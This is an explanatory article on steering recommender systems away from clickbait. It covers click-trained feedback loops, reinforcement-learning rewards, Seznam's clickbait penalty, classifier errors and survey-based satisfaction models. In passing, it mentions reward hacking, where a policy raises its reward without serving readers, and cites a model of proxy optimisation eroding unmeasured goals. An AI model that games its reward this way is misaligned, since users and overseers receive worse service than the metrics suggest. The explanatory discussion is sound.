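# Reinforcement learning for steering recommender systems away from clickbait

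## How recommenders rank content and why clickbait rises

A recommender system is software that chooses which articles, videos or posts a particular user will see. Many recommenders learn from clicks: they predict which items a user will click and rank those highest. This makes them vulnerable to clickbait, because a click on an article that disappoints is recorded the same way as a click on a good one. Google (2026) named reducing clickbait among the aims of its February update to Discover, a personalised article feed. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for them, and shifts towards those that score well. Engineers can use it to retrain a recommender on a score that also counts what happens after the click.

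### Clickbait and engagement bait

Researchers and platforms do not agree on what clickbait is. At Facebook, El-Arini and Tang (2014), in *News Feed FYI*, described it as a link whose headline urges people to click while telling them little about what they will find. Their colleagues Babu, Liu and Zhang (2017), in *New Updates to Reduce Clickbait Headlines*, separated headlines that withhold information ("When She Looked Under Her Couch Cushions And Saw THIS…") from headlines that exaggerate ("WOW! Ginger tea is the secret to everlasting youth"), and built a separate signal to detect each kind.

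Withholding information works by opening a *curiosity gap*. The psychologist George Loewenstein describes curiosity as a feeling of deprivation that arises when people notice a gap in what they know. *Te Ahorré Un Click* (Mordecki, Moncecchi and Couto, 2025) defines clickbait as deliberately leaving out part of the information so that readers grow curious and click. Under this definition, a headline inviting readers to "find out here" the price of Argentina's unofficial dollar is clickbait even though the article gives the price, while a lurid headline that tells the whole story is not. The narrow definition makes labelling more consistent. Three annotators who applied it to 3,500 Spanish-language news tweets reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.825, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. Earlier datasets with yes-or-no labels had reported between 0.36 and 0.73.

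A *misleading title*, by contrast, promises something the content does not contain. Google's *Discover content policies* forbid such previews. Meta's current guideline, *Clickbait Links*, starts from misleading expectations and treats withholding information as one way to create them. The difference matters for a recommender because a misled reader doesn't get what they clicked for, whereas a reader who wanted the withheld dollar price and found it has lost only a few seconds. A classifier that uses only titles can often detect a withheld detail, but detecting a false promise requires the article itself or data on what readers do after opening it.

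Clickbait tends to win more clicks, within limits. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025), in *When curiosity gaps backfire*, analysed 8,977 headline experiments that the publisher Upworthy ran between 2013 and 2015, scoring each headline for how concrete its wording was. They measured success by click-through rate (CTR), which is clicks divided by impressions (showings of an item to a user). Among the most concrete sets of headlines, their model predicts a CTR of 1.17% for a vaguer headline and 1.06% for a more concrete one. Among the vaguest sets, it predicts 0.86% for the vaguer headline and 0.91% for the more concrete one. Extra concreteness significantly lowered clicks in the range that held 50.9% of the experiments, and significantly raised them in the range that held only 8.7%. Upworthy was famous for clickbait, so its visitors may have had an unusual taste for vague headlines. But Blahut,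 Koupil and colleagues (2025), in *Clickbait Mitigation in Industrial Recommender System*, report that clickbait titles also generally have a higher CTR than other titles on the content platform of the Czech web company Seznam.cz.

*Engagement bait* openly asks for a reaction. *Fighting Engagement Bait on Facebook* (Silverman and Huang, 2017) gives the example "LIKE this if you're an Aries!" Meta's *Engagement Bait* guideline covers requests for votes, shares, comments, tags and likes, but exempts posts with a specific purpose, such as finding a missing person or sharing a petition. Users can react without opening anything, so engagement bait inflates the count of likes or comments. A platform that switched from ranking by clicks to ranking by likes would therefore swap clickbait for engagement bait.

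### From catalogue to feed

A large recommender cannot evaluate every item closely for every user, so it narrows the choices in stages. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025), the platform first removes items that break its rules. It then retrieves promising candidates from a pool that can contain billions of items, using a computation light enough to work at that scale. After retrieval, according to an introductory textbook from Manning, the system filters out items the user has already consumed, scores the rest with one or more models, and sorts them by score and any applicable business rules.

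In Seznam's feed, for example, a neural network predicts how likely a user is to click an item (pCTR) and how long they would spend on it. A formula combines the two predictions into a single score. The feed shows the results in batches of 20 as the user scrolls. The system logs the user's behavior, including which items they click and how long they stay. These logs provide the CTR and the *bounce rate*, the share of clicks after which the user leaves almost at once. They also provide training data for the model, which trains on new data every five minutes, according to Blahut and colleagues.

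Training on clicks alone has a precise form. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Clicks can be Cheating*, write it as a search for the model parameters $\theta$ that make the total prediction error smallest:

$$\bar\theta=\arg\min_\theta\sum_{(u,i)} l\big(s_\theta(u,i),\,\bar Y_{u,i}\big)$$

Here $s_\theta(u,i)$ is the model's score for user $u$ and item $i$, and $\bar Y_{u,i}$ is 1 if the user clicked and 0 if not. The function $l$ measures how far the score is from $\bar Y_{u,i}$. The sum does not measure whether the user was glad to have clicked.

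Wang and colleagues split each item's features into those the user sees before clicking, such as the title and cover image, and those the user encounters only afterwards. The pre-click features cause the click, so a model trained to predict clicks learns to rely on them and neglect the rest. They argue that giving the model better descriptions of the content therefore helps little, because the training objective does little to reward using them. As a result, an item with an attractive title and poor content ranks above one with a plainer title and good content.

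### How clicks return to the ranking

An invented example makes the arithmetic plain. Two titles compete for the same place in a news feed, and each has had 1,000 impressions.

| Invented figures, per 1,000 impressions | Honest title | Bait title |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 40 | 80 |
| Reading time per click | 60 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Total reading time | 2,400 seconds | 1,600 seconds |

The bait title gets 80 clicks to the honest title's 40, but only 1,600 seconds of reading time to the honest title's 2,400. A model that fits the click data will assign accurate pCTRs of 0.08 to the bait and 0.04 to the honest title. Suppose the feed uses those predictions to allocate another 2,000 impressions, giving 1,600 to the bait and 400 to the honest title. Clicks rise 20%, from 120 to 144, which would look like an improvement to anyone tracking only clicks, but total reading time falls 12%, from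 4,000 seconds to 3,520.

The new clicks then go back into the training data. Of the 144 clicks in the second round, 128 belong to the bait, so the data contains many more examples of success for bait than for plain titles. The model can then also predict more clicks for new items with similar wording before anyone has clicked on them. The primer *Recommender Systems* (2023) uses the term *feedback loop* for any recommender that learns from users' reactions to its own output. Wang and colleagues call this one a "vicious spiral". El-Arini and Tang had described it at Facebook in 2014, where click-bait posts drew many clicks, so the feed showed them to more people and placed them higher. Yet in a Facebook survey, 80% of the time people preferred headlines that helped them decide before clicking. The loop also rewards creators who write bait, which gives them a reason to write more of it.

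Platforms no longer rely on clicks alone. YouTube added watch time in 2012, which immediately cut views by 20%, and later added surveys in which viewers rate videos from one to five stars, according to a 2021 YouTube post by Cristos Goodrow, its vice-president of engineering. In 2014, Facebook began to weigh how long people spent away from Facebook after clicking a link.

Reading time is a better measure than clicks, but using it has not eliminated clickbait. Seznam's ranker already predicted reading time when Blahut and colleagues set out to reduce clickbait, and they found that some bait titles hold readers' interest well. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a general reason to expect problems with any measure that covers only some of a designer's goals. In its illustrative model, a designer has four goals: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content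 diversity and community well-being. Users' attention is finite, so more of one eventually means less of another. If the system optimises only revenue and engagement quality, overall value rises at first, levels off and then falls, as the system takes resources from the two goals it does not measure. The same happens with any other pair of goals. The model is theoretical and its quantities are invented, so it cannot predict how soon the fall would come on a real platform. It suggests that a ranking measure can perform well in early tests and still cause harm when optimised more heavily.

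### Reinforcement learning in a news feed

Click prediction is *supervised learning*, in which a model learns from past cases with known outcomes to predict the outcomes of new ones. Reinforcement learning adjusts what to show according to how well each choice turned out. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) defines the usual terms, which apply to a news feed as follows.

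- The *state* $S_t$ is what the system knows about the user at step $t$, for instance the articles the user has opened so far.
- The *action* $A_t$ is the article the system recommends.
- The *policy* $\pi(a\mid s,\theta)$ is the rule, usually a neural network with parameters $\theta$, that gives each article $a$ a probability of being the recommendation in state $s$.
- The *reward* $R_{t+1}$ is the number that follows the recommendation. It could be 1 for a click, the seconds of reading, or a mixture that subtracts points for clickbait.

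After the user reacts, the state changes and the system recommends again. Training aims for the largest *discounted return*, the sum of present and future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t=R_{t+1}+\gamma R_{t+2}+\gamma^2R_{t+3}+\dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In another invented example, a user always clicks a bait title and then closes the app in annoyance, but stays for three honest titles and clicks each with 60% probability. If each click earns a reward of 1, the bait returns 1 in total. The honest titles return $0.6+0.6\gamma+0.6\gamma^2$ on average, which is 0.6 when $\gamma=0$ and about 1.63 when $\gamma=0.9$. A system with a high enough $\gamma$ can therefore learn to avoid bait even when clicks are its only reward, provided that bait does drive people away and that this effect appears in the data.

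When $\gamma=0$, the problem has one step, and a recommendation's effect on the user's next state does not matter. Researchers call one-step problems *bandits*, after slot machines, and Lin and colleagues leave them out of their survey because they differ from full, multi-step reinforcement learning. One-step problems are much easier to handle because they don't require estimating how today's recommendation changes tomorrow's behaviour. However, training can then account for the harm clickbait does only if that harm appears in the immediate reward.

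To improve a policy, a *policy-gradient* method works out which small change in $\theta$ would raise the expected return, written $J(\theta)$, and takes a step that way. The basic version is REINFORCE:

$$\nabla J(\theta)\;\propto\;\mathbb E_\pi\big[\,G_t\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi(A_t\mid S_t,\theta)\,\big]$$

The term $\nabla_\theta\ln\pi$ is the direction in parameter space that makes the recommended article more likely next time. The return $G_t$ sets how far to move, so articles with high returns become more likely to be recommended and the others less likely. $\mathbb E_\pi$ means an average over recommendations that the current policy makes. A platform's logs usually come from an older policy, in which case the formula needs a correction.

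Return to the two titles in the table, and let a single parameter control the choice between them, so that the probability of showing the bait is $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta=0$ each title appears half the time. For this one-step problem the average gradient works out as

$$p(1-p)\,(r_{\text{bait}}-r_{\text{honest}})$$

where $r$ is the average reward per impression. If the reward is clicks, the gradient is $0.25\times(0.08-0.04)=+0.01$, and training shows the bait more often. If the reward is seconds of reading, it is $0.25\times(1.6-2.4)=-0.2$, and training shows the bait less often. A single step of size 1 along that second gradient cuts the bait's share from 50% to about 45%. The algorithm is identical in both cases, so whether it spreads clickbait or suppresses it depends on the reward.

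In practice, training updates are based on single impressions rather than these averages. The updates vary widely because, in the example, more than nine impressions in ten bring no click, while an occasional reader stays for a minute. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline from each reward. The average impression in the even split earns 2 seconds of reading, so with that as the baseline, an ignored title scores −2 and a 60-second read scores +58. This difference is called the *advantage*. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the chosen article leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities always sum to one. A well-chosen baseline also makes the updates less erratic.

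In an *actor-critic* method a second model, the *critic*, learns to estimate the reward to expect, while the *actor* is the policy that makes the recommendations. The one-step update that Lin and colleagues give replaces $G_t$ with

$$R_{t+1}+\gamma\,\hat v(S_{t+1})-\hat v(S_t)$$

where $\hat v(s)$ is the critic's estimate of the return still to come from state $s$. The expression compares what happened, plus what now seems likely to follow, with what the critic expected beforehand. If a bait title earns a click and the user then quits, the middle term drops to zero and the bait gets less credit. The two models learn from each other's output, and Lin and colleagues note that this coupling makes training unstable.

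One more quantity limits how much a recommender can change. A production ranker already holds a great deal of knowledge about what people want to read, and a new reward can damage it, especially if the policy finds a way to raise the reward without serving readers any better (*reward hacking*). Engineers therefore keep a frozen copy of the old ranker as a *reference model* and add a cost, the *KL penalty*, that grows as the new policy departs from it. The cost uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two sets of probabilities $p$ and $q$ over the same articles is

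$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The divergence is zero when $p$ and $q$ agree everywhere. Take a reference model that shows the bait and honest titles equally often. A new policy that shows them 45% and 55% of the time has a divergence of about 0.005, while one that shows them 10% and 90% of the time has a divergence of about 0.51, roughly a hundred times as much. Drastic changes are therefore penalized far more than small ones. The order of $p$ and $q$ also matters. Blahut and colleagues put the reference model first, which makes the divergence infinite if the new policy gives zero probability to anything the reference model would sometimes show. The new policy can therefore make a bait title rare but cannot remove it altogether.

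## Scoring items for clickbait and turning the score into a reward

A reward that subtracts points for clickbait requires a clickbait score for each item. Seznam gets this score from a BERT-like model, a neural network that processes text, which Blahut and colleagues trained on a large set of annotated titles. The model takes a title and outputs a score $c$ between 0 (no clickbait) and 1 (clickbait). They kept this classifier fixed in all their experiments, so training the recommender could not change the scores used to judge it.

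### From labelled titles to a score

The usual training data are titles that people have labelled as clickbait ($y=1$) or not ($y=0$). The network computes a raw score $z$ for each title, which can be any number, and a *sigmoid* function squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1:

$$c=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training then adjusts the network to reduce its total *cross-entropy* loss, which Chawla, Dhiman and colleagues (2026), in *ClickGuard*, write for a single title as

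$$-\big[\,y\ln c+(1-y)\ln(1-c)\,\big]$$

A clickbait title that scores 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, while one that scores 0.1 adds 2.30. Confident mistakes therefore cost the most.

With yes-or-no labels, $c$ is a probability, and 0.5 means that the title is as likely to be clickbait as not. Clickbait can also be scored by degree, so that 0.5 means a moderately clickbaity title. *The Clickbait Challenge 2017* (Potthast and Hagen, 2018) describes a competition that took this approach because the organisers thought every message containing a link baits readers to some extent. Five people rated each of 38,517 tweets from 27 news publishers on a four-point scale from "not" to "heavily" clickbaiting, and entrants had to predict the average rating. The raters agreed poorly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.21 on the four grades and 0.36 after the organisers merged them into two. A reward formula applies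 the same penalty to a score of 0.5 whether it reflects uncertainty or moderate clickbait.

Researchers usually report accuracy with three figures. *Precision* is the share of flagged titles that are clickbait, *recall* is the share of clickbait titles that the classifier flags, and *F1* is the harmonic mean of the two. The classifier in *Click it or Leave it* (Michaluk, Kubita and colleagues, 2026) reached a precision of 0.922, a recall of 0.896 and an F1 of 0.909, using a balanced sample of headlines from the Clickbait Challenge and two datasets on the data-sharing site Kaggle. It combines an *embedding*, a list of 1,000 numbers that represents a title's meaning, with 15 simpler measures such as the use of superlatives and of the word "you". Embeddings alone gave an F1 of 0.864.

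General-purpose language models did worse when researchers simply asked them whether a title was clickbait. Gemini-3 Flash, given some examples, scored 0.84 on the same task. *An Interpretable Benchmark for Clickbait Detection and Tactic Attribution* (2025) reports a wider gap, with a BERT model trained on the task scoring 0.91 and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash scoring between 0.40 and 0.47. The two language models are older, and differing definitions of clickbait may explain part of the gap. Mordecki and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored only 0.37 on their Spanish tweets, against 0.84 for a trained model. They suggest that GPT-4's training texts contain conflicting ideas of what clickbait is.

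Some of the highest published scores are misleading. Chawla and colleagues report 96.93% accuracy on 32,000 headlines from outlets that include BuzzFeed, ViralStories, The Guardian and Wikinews. Mordecki and colleagues warn that some popular datasets label every headline from a reputable outlet as honest and every headline from a notorious one as clickbait. A classifier can then score well by recognising each outlet's style or usual topics. On the Clickbait Challenge tweets, which people rated individually, the best F1 score that Mordecki and colleagues found in earlier work was 0.74.

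### How false positives hurt honest publishers

Even a good classifier can penalise many honest titles if most titles are honest. *ClickGuard* (Michaluk, Kubita and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the Warsaw team, describes a browser extension unrelated to Chawla's system. Its classifier wrongly flagged 150 of 2,007 honest titles (7.5%) and caught 1,785 of 1,993 clickbait titles (89.6%). Half of that test set was clickbait, but the share varies widely in real feeds. *Clickbait Identification using Neural Networks* (Thomas, 2017) cites an analysis of the 20 most prolific English-language news publishers on Twitter, where the clickbait share ranged from 8% to 51%. The Clickbait Challenge's published results imply a share of about 24% in its test set.

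Partner websites submit about 3,000 articles a day to Seznam's news feed, according to Seznam's *Report March 2026* (2026). The table uses that number as a realistic volume and applies the Warsaw classifier's error rates to it. Seznam's own classifier may have higher or lower error rates.

| Share of titles that are clickbait | Clickbait titles flagged | Honest titles flagged | Honest titles as a share of all flagged |
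|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 1,370 | 110 | 7% |
| 24% | 645 | 170 | 21% |
| 8% | 215 | 206 | 49% |

When 8% of titles are clickbait, almost half of the flagged titles are not clickbait. A publisher that never used clickbait would still have about one title in 13 wrongly flagged.

These errors probably affect some publishers more than others, because honest titles can share features with clickbait. Mordecki and colleagues give the example of a headline in which the question "Football or rugby?" is immediately followed by the answer, Gaelic football. Another of their examples said that New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, had resigned over "the sexual harassment scandal" without explaining the scandal, but readers at the time already knew about it. A magazine that often uses questions or the word "you" in honest titles could therefore lose more reach than it should.

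One safeguard is human review. Seznam runs automated checks, including clickbait detection, on the 3,000 submissions it receives each day and publishes about 2,000 of them. Its editors also review nearly half of all submissions. Another safeguard is to judge each publisher on many titles at once. When Facebook began penalising exaggeration and omission in headlines, Poynter (2017) reported that most publishers would keep their reach and that the penalty would fall on those who posted clickbait frequently. At the Warsaw error rates, a publisher with no clickbait would receive about 7 flags per 100 titles, and one with 51% clickbait would receive about 49. The two can therefore be told apart even though many individual flags are wrong. But averaging does not help a publisher whose ordinary style triggers the classifier.

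### Bait that the rules miss

A classifier learns from labels that annotators assign using written rules, so both the classifier and the annotators can miss a new trick. TikTok's rules cover 12 kinds of clickbait, which the company calls *sub-issues*. *When Rules Fall Short* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant that those rules did not cover, in which creators used "#teamwork" stickers to attract likes and follows. TikTok defines clickbait as manipulation that inflates engagement figures, so much of what it counts as clickbait is engagement bait.

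Its staff used to find such tricks by hand, which took 25.8 days on average from spotting a suspicious video to updating the rules. Yu and colleagues built an *agent*, a program in which a language model that can also process images works through a task and calls other tools. The agent proceeds in four steps:

1. It looks for videos that break the purpose of the rules, whatever their wording. It asks whether engagement reflects genuine interest, whether the video treats other creators unfairly and whether it spoils the viewer's experience.
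2. It sets aside videos that the existing rules already cover, consulting TikTok's current classifiers when it is unsure.
3. It groups the rest. A video that resembles a known sub-issue counts as a variant of it, while the others form new clusters. One cluster turned out to be "game bait", which uses games or interactive choices to draw reactions.
4. It drafts new rules for people to review. Annotators then use the approved rules to label training data for the next classifier.

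The new process takes 7.7 days, and human review accounts for 7.0 of them.

The agent makes many mistakes. Yu and colleagues had it sort 24,670 videos into four categories: normal, covered by the rules, a variant of a known sub-issue, or a new sub-issue. Only 5.3% belonged to the last two categories. The best version of the agent had 59.08% precision and 70.49% recall, compared with 32.99% and 45.15% for the best model they trained on labelled examples. The agent mistook two normal videos for cliffhanger bait because they contained the words "Part 2". Human review is therefore essential before its rules affect anyone's reach.

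The improved rules helped in live use. Yu and colleagues labelled the same training data under the old and the new rules, trained a classifier on each version and gave the two classifiers equal traffic. Videos with new kinds of clickbait received about 47 of every million views under the old rules and 40 under the new ones, a fall of 14.9%. The relative gain is useful, but these videos made up a tiny share of views even under the old rules.

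Creators can also disguise existing clickbait by changing its style. Hasan, Soumik and Shahid (2026), in *Emotion-Aware Clickbait Attack in Social Media*, found that detectors with over 99% accuracy on original clickbait titles missed many of them after a language model restyled them. A classifier that stays fixed during training therefore needs regular updates afterwards.

### Scoring depth

A low clickbait score means only that a title does not look like bait; the article or video behind it may still be poor. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Content Depth Matters in Short-Video Recommendation*, propose a positive measure, the Content Depth Score, which rates from 0 to 6 how far a video develops its topic. A video at level 0 mainly offers emotion, humour or spectacle. At level 1 it gives an isolated opinion or label, at level 2 it explains a single idea, and at level 3 it shows how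 to do something. At level 4 it explains a mechanism, at level 5 it weighs evidence, and at level 6 it builds a general principle that viewers can apply elsewhere.

Five people rated a sample of videos, and the researchers tested six language models against the median human rating. The best, Qwen3.7-Max, matched that rating exactly 78% of the time. They then used it to label about 150,000 videos from their captions, categories and speech transcripts.

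If a platform used this score as a reward, creators might try to inflate it by talking longer. Deng and colleagues tested this by padding transcripts with meaningless text. Making them about 50% longer changed the level of only 2% of shallow videos and 5% of medium ones. The category label had more influence. When the researchers relabeled deep videos with a category typical of shallow ones, such as comedy or dance, 26% moved by one or two levels.

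Deng and colleagues also ran 13 recommendation algorithms on the data and measured the average depth of each user's top 20 videos. On a scale from 0 to 100, the algorithms scored between 6.7 and 7.6 on the full dataset, while choosing videos at random scored 6.6. These scores suggest that the catalogue itself is shallow and that the algorithms neither favour nor avoid depth much. The researchers instead conclude that recommenders favour shallow videos, which fits the figures less well.

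The score has two drawbacks as a reward. It relies on text, so it cannot rate a video whose value lies in its pictures or music. It also, by design, rates comedy and dance low, even when viewers get what the title promised. A platform that rewarded depth alone would therefore penalise accurately titled entertainment along with clickbait.

### Seznam's reward, term by term

Blahut and colleagues combined the clickbait score with the ranker's pCTR:

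$$L_R=\log\!\left(\frac{1-c}{c}\right)\,(2\,pCTR-1)$$

The first factor is the logarithm of the odds that the title is *not* clickbait. It is positive when $c$ is below 0.5, zero at 0.5 and negative above it. If $c$ comes from a sigmoid, the factor equals $-z$, where $z$ is the classifier's raw score. The second factor rescales pCTR from [0, 1] to [−1, +1].

When pCTR is 0.8, the second factor is 0.6. With natural logarithms, a title with $c=0.9$ gives $\ln(0.1/0.9)\times0.6=-2.197\times0.6\approx-1.32$, and a title with $c=0.1$ gives $+1.32$. If a larger value is better, the formula works as intended, because predicting many clicks raises the value for an honest title and lowers it for bait.

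However, Blahut and colleagues present $L_R$ as a loss, which training tries to make *small*. The effect of a change in pCTR is

$$\frac{\partial L_R}{\partial\,pCTR}=2\log\!\left(\frac{1-c}{c}\right)$$

which is about −4.39 at $c=0.9$. Raising the pCTR of a bait title therefore lowers the loss, so minimising the printed formula would promote clickbait. Their reinforcement learning method has the same problem, because it trains the critic to predict $-L_R$ and the actor to seek high values from the critic. Yet both methods reduced clickbait in live tests. The sign that fits those results is the reverse of the printed one: $L_R$ works as a reward to maximise, and the matching loss is $-L_R$. The paper may contain a misprint, or Seznam's code may define $c$ the other way round.

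Even with the right sign, the formula can give bait a higher reward than an honest title. Most real pCTRs are far below 0.5, which makes the second factor negative for almost every item. In the earlier invented example, the honest title has a pCTR of 0.04 and the bait title has 0.08. If their clickbait scores are 0.1 and 0.9, their rewards are −2.02 and +1.85. This does no harm when training adjusts pCTR directly, because only the slope of the reward matters then, and it still favours the honest title. But a method that compared the two rewards to decide which title to show would choose the bait.

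The logarithm also grows without limit in magnitude as $c$ approaches 0 or 1. The first factor is −0.41 at $c=0.6$, −4.60 at $c=0.99$ and −6.91 at $c=0.999$, and it is infinite at exactly 0 or 1. A few titles with extreme scores, including honest ones that the classifier has confidently misjudged, can therefore dominate training. A simple remedy is to restrict $c$ to a range such as 0.01 to 0.99, which keeps the factor between −4.6 and +4.6. Blahut and colleagues do not mention such a restriction.

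The last difficulty is *calibration*, the match between predicted and actual click rates. $L_R$ is a straight line in pCTR, so it has no best value between the extremes. On its own it would push predictions all the way to 1 for titles with $c$ below 0.5 and to 0 for the rest. The ordinary click loss pulls the other way. Suppose that this loss is cross-entropy, that a title's true click rate is $q$, and that engineers add the corrected term with weight $w$. A model flexible enough to fit each title separately then settles at the prediction $p$ that satisfies

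$$p-q=2w\log\!\left(\frac{1-c}{c}\right)p(1-p)$$

The table solves this equation for the same two titles.

| Weight $w$ | Honest title (true rate 0.04) | Bait title (true rate 0.08) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.080 |
| 0.1 | 0.068 | 0.057 |
| 0.5 | 0.576 | 0.025 |

A weight of 0.1 is enough to put the honest title first, but that title's predicted click rate is then 70% too high. At 0.5, the model predicts that more than half of users will click a title that only 4% click. Errors of this size would also upset the balance between pCTR and predicted reading time in Seznam's ranking formula.

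## Rewards built from surveys and inferred satisfaction

A clickbait score rates a title, so it cannot show whether a particular user was glad to have opened the item. The simplest way to find out is to ask, and many platforms put short surveys in their feeds. Few users answer, so engineers train a model on the answers they get to predict the rest. Engineers can also try to infer satisfaction without surveys, using each user's clicks, likes and other reactions.

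### The same behaviour, different ratings

Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues at Google, in *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (first posted in 2022, published in 2025), analysed more than two million interactions that users of a commercial platform had rated from one to five. They compared each rating with the *completion ratio*, the time a user spent on an item divided by the item's length. Higher ratings went with higher median completion ratios, so the ratio gives some information about satisfaction. But the ratios varied widely at every rating, and interactions with similar ratios received very different ratings. For example, a viewer who watches a whole video waiting for a revelation that never comes has the same completion ratio as one who enjoyed all of it.

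Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports a similar gap. Facebook asked viewers of its short videos how well a video matched their interests, then used the answers to check its existing rules of thumb for inferring interest. Viewers agreed with only 48.3% of the matches that the rules identified. A model trained on the survey answers raised this precision to 63.2%, and raised recall from 45.4% to 66.1%. Although more than a third of the model's positive predictions were still wrong, adding its score to Facebook's ranking formula in a test with over 10 million users increased high survey ratings by 5.4% and reduced low ones by 6.84%.

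### Predicting the missing ratings

Users answer only about 2% of Google's surveys, and the platform surveys few interactions, so roughly one interaction in several thousand has a rating. Adding only these ratings to the reward would change almost nothing, so Christakopoulou and colleagues built a recommender that predicts the missing ones.

One part of their network combines the user's history with details such as the time of day and the device to produce a list of numbers called the user state. Each item has its own list of numbers. One output, or *head*, uses these lists to calculate the probability of recommending each item. The researchers added a second head that uses the same lists to predict the probability that the user would rate the item 4 or 5. They trained this second head only on interactions that have a survey answer.

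Training normally uses a head's errors to adjust everything that feeds it. Here the researchers *stopped the gradient*, so the satisfaction head's errors adjust only the head itself. The head can still use what the network has learned from abundant behavioural data, but the few survey answers cannot change the shared part of the network that the recommendations depend on.

The reward is then a product:

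$$\tilde R = R^{e}\times \hat R^{u}$$

Here $R^e$ is the observed engagement, such as time spent, and $\hat R^u$ comes from the predicted satisfaction. The policy learns from this reward with REINFORCE, plus a correction for logs that earlier policies produced. Early in training the satisfaction head's predictions are poor, so the policy first trains on engagement alone and switches to the product once the head has learned enough.

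Most survey answers were favourable, so a head could score well by predicting that everyone is satisfied. To counter this, the researchers gave each rating of 1 to 3 extra weight (weights of 3 and 5 worked best) and then recalibrated the predictions to match the true proportions.

Multiplying the reward by the raw predicted probability was too weak a correction. In live tests, it reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement. A cut-off worked better. The system multiplies the reward by the predicted probability if that probability exceeds 0.75, and otherwise sets the reward to zero.

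| Invented figures | Bait video | Honest video |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing time | 40 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Predicted probability of a 4 or 5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Reward from engagement alone | 40 | 30 |
| Reward from the product | 24 | 27 |
| Reward from the product with the cut-off | 0 | 27 |

The product puts the honest video only slightly ahead, while the cut-off removes any gain from showing the bait.

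However, the user state alone predicted ratings as well as all the item features together, which suggests that the head partly learns how generously each person rates. That doesn't help in choosing between two items for the same person. A harsh rater might also fall below the 0.75 cut-off on almost everything, and the policy would then learn little from that person's behaviour.

The live test ran for over a month and compared the new reward with one based on engagement alone. Five-star survey answers rose by 0.48%, and one- and two-star answers fell by 1.89%. Because survey answers are rare, the researchers also used a separate model to estimate satisfaction for every interaction. By that measure, satisfied engagement rose by 0.23% and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93%, both statistically significant. Likes rose by 0.53%, dislikes fell by 1.11% and dismissals fell by 3.03%. The changes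 are small, but the retrained model only nominated candidates, and a separate ranker made the final choice.

### When the prediction is too high

A policy trained to maximize predicted ratings will also favor items whose ratings the model overestimates. Suppose 1,000 videos would each satisfy 70% of viewers, and the predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. About 159 of the videos will pass a 75% cut-off by mistake. If the errors are systematic, for instance because a style of bait resembles well-rated videos, creators can copy the features that the model overrates.

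Google's set-up has some protection against errors in the reward. The model that measured the results differed in design and inputs from the one that supplied the reward, so an error specific to the reward would not automatically count as a success. Real survey answers also improved, as did likes, dislikes and dismissals, which the satisfaction head did not use as inputs or labels. The system also trained continuously on new interactions, with a delay of less than 24 hours, so viewers' ratings of an overpromoted item could eventually correct its score.

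These protections have limits. At one survey answer per several thousand interactions, collecting 100 ratings of a new item takes several hundred thousand interactions. The measuring model also predicts survey answers, so any fault in the surveys could affect both models. Christakopoulou and colleagues found that predicting "satisfied or not" worked better than predicting the exact rating. They suggest this may be because the measuring model was trained with a similar loss, in which case part of the measured gain came from that similarity.

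### Who answers the survey

People are more likely to answer surveys when they are pleased. An earlier Google paper by Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (2020), found that response rates rose with the rating. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) describes the same problem in a customer chat service. It predicted the missing ratings from chat logs and concluded that customers who gave no rating had probably had worse experiences.

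The usual remedy is *inverse propensity weighting*. A second model predicts how likely each user is to answer a survey about a given item, and training weights each answer by one divided by that probability. For example, a platform might survey 1,000 fans, of whom 80% are satisfied and 4% answer, and 1,000 casual viewers, of whom 40% are satisfied and 1% answer. If satisfaction does not affect who answers within each group, the platform receives 40 answers from fans, 32 favourable, and 10 from casual viewers, 4 favourable. The raw average is 72%, although only 60% of all viewers are satisfied. Weighting each fan's answer by 25 and each casual viewer's by 100 gives 1,200 satisfied viewers out of 2,000, the correct 60%.

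Google trained the response model together with the satisfaction model. It also limited the weights to a fixed range so that a few rare answers would not dominate, accepting that some bias would remain. In a live test, the weighted model reduced unsatisfying engagement overall, with the largest reduction among users who seldom answer surveys. Unsatisfying engagement rose slightly among users who answer most often.

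Weighting can only correct for differences that the response model captures. Suppose disappointed casual viewers are less likely to answer than satisfied ones, so 6 of their 10 answers are favourable instead of 4. The same weights now give 70%, and the error can't be detected from the data. This is a particular concern with clickbait because users who feel cheated may leave without answering.

TikTok uses a similar correction. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes surveys that ask users whether they liked a video and whether it was suitable for the platform. The number of surveys a user has answered before is one of the most important inputs to the response model. After TikTok launched the survey-based system, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. These figures reflect the whole system, so they don't show how much the weighting contributed.

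Random assignment does not remove the bias either. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out that response bias can differ between the groups in an A/B test. If a new version of a feed makes annoyed users skip the survey, its average rating goes up even though nobody is happier. Reports, dislikes and dismissals are therefore a useful check on survey results, even though few people use them.

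### Questionnaires inside the ranker

Google puts predicted satisfaction into a reward, while the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou trains its ranking model directly on questionnaire answers. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-tap question at the bottom of the screen, "Are you satisfied with this video?", which users can answer with "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain". The question appears on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those shown it respond, so fewer than one view in 10,000 produces an answer.

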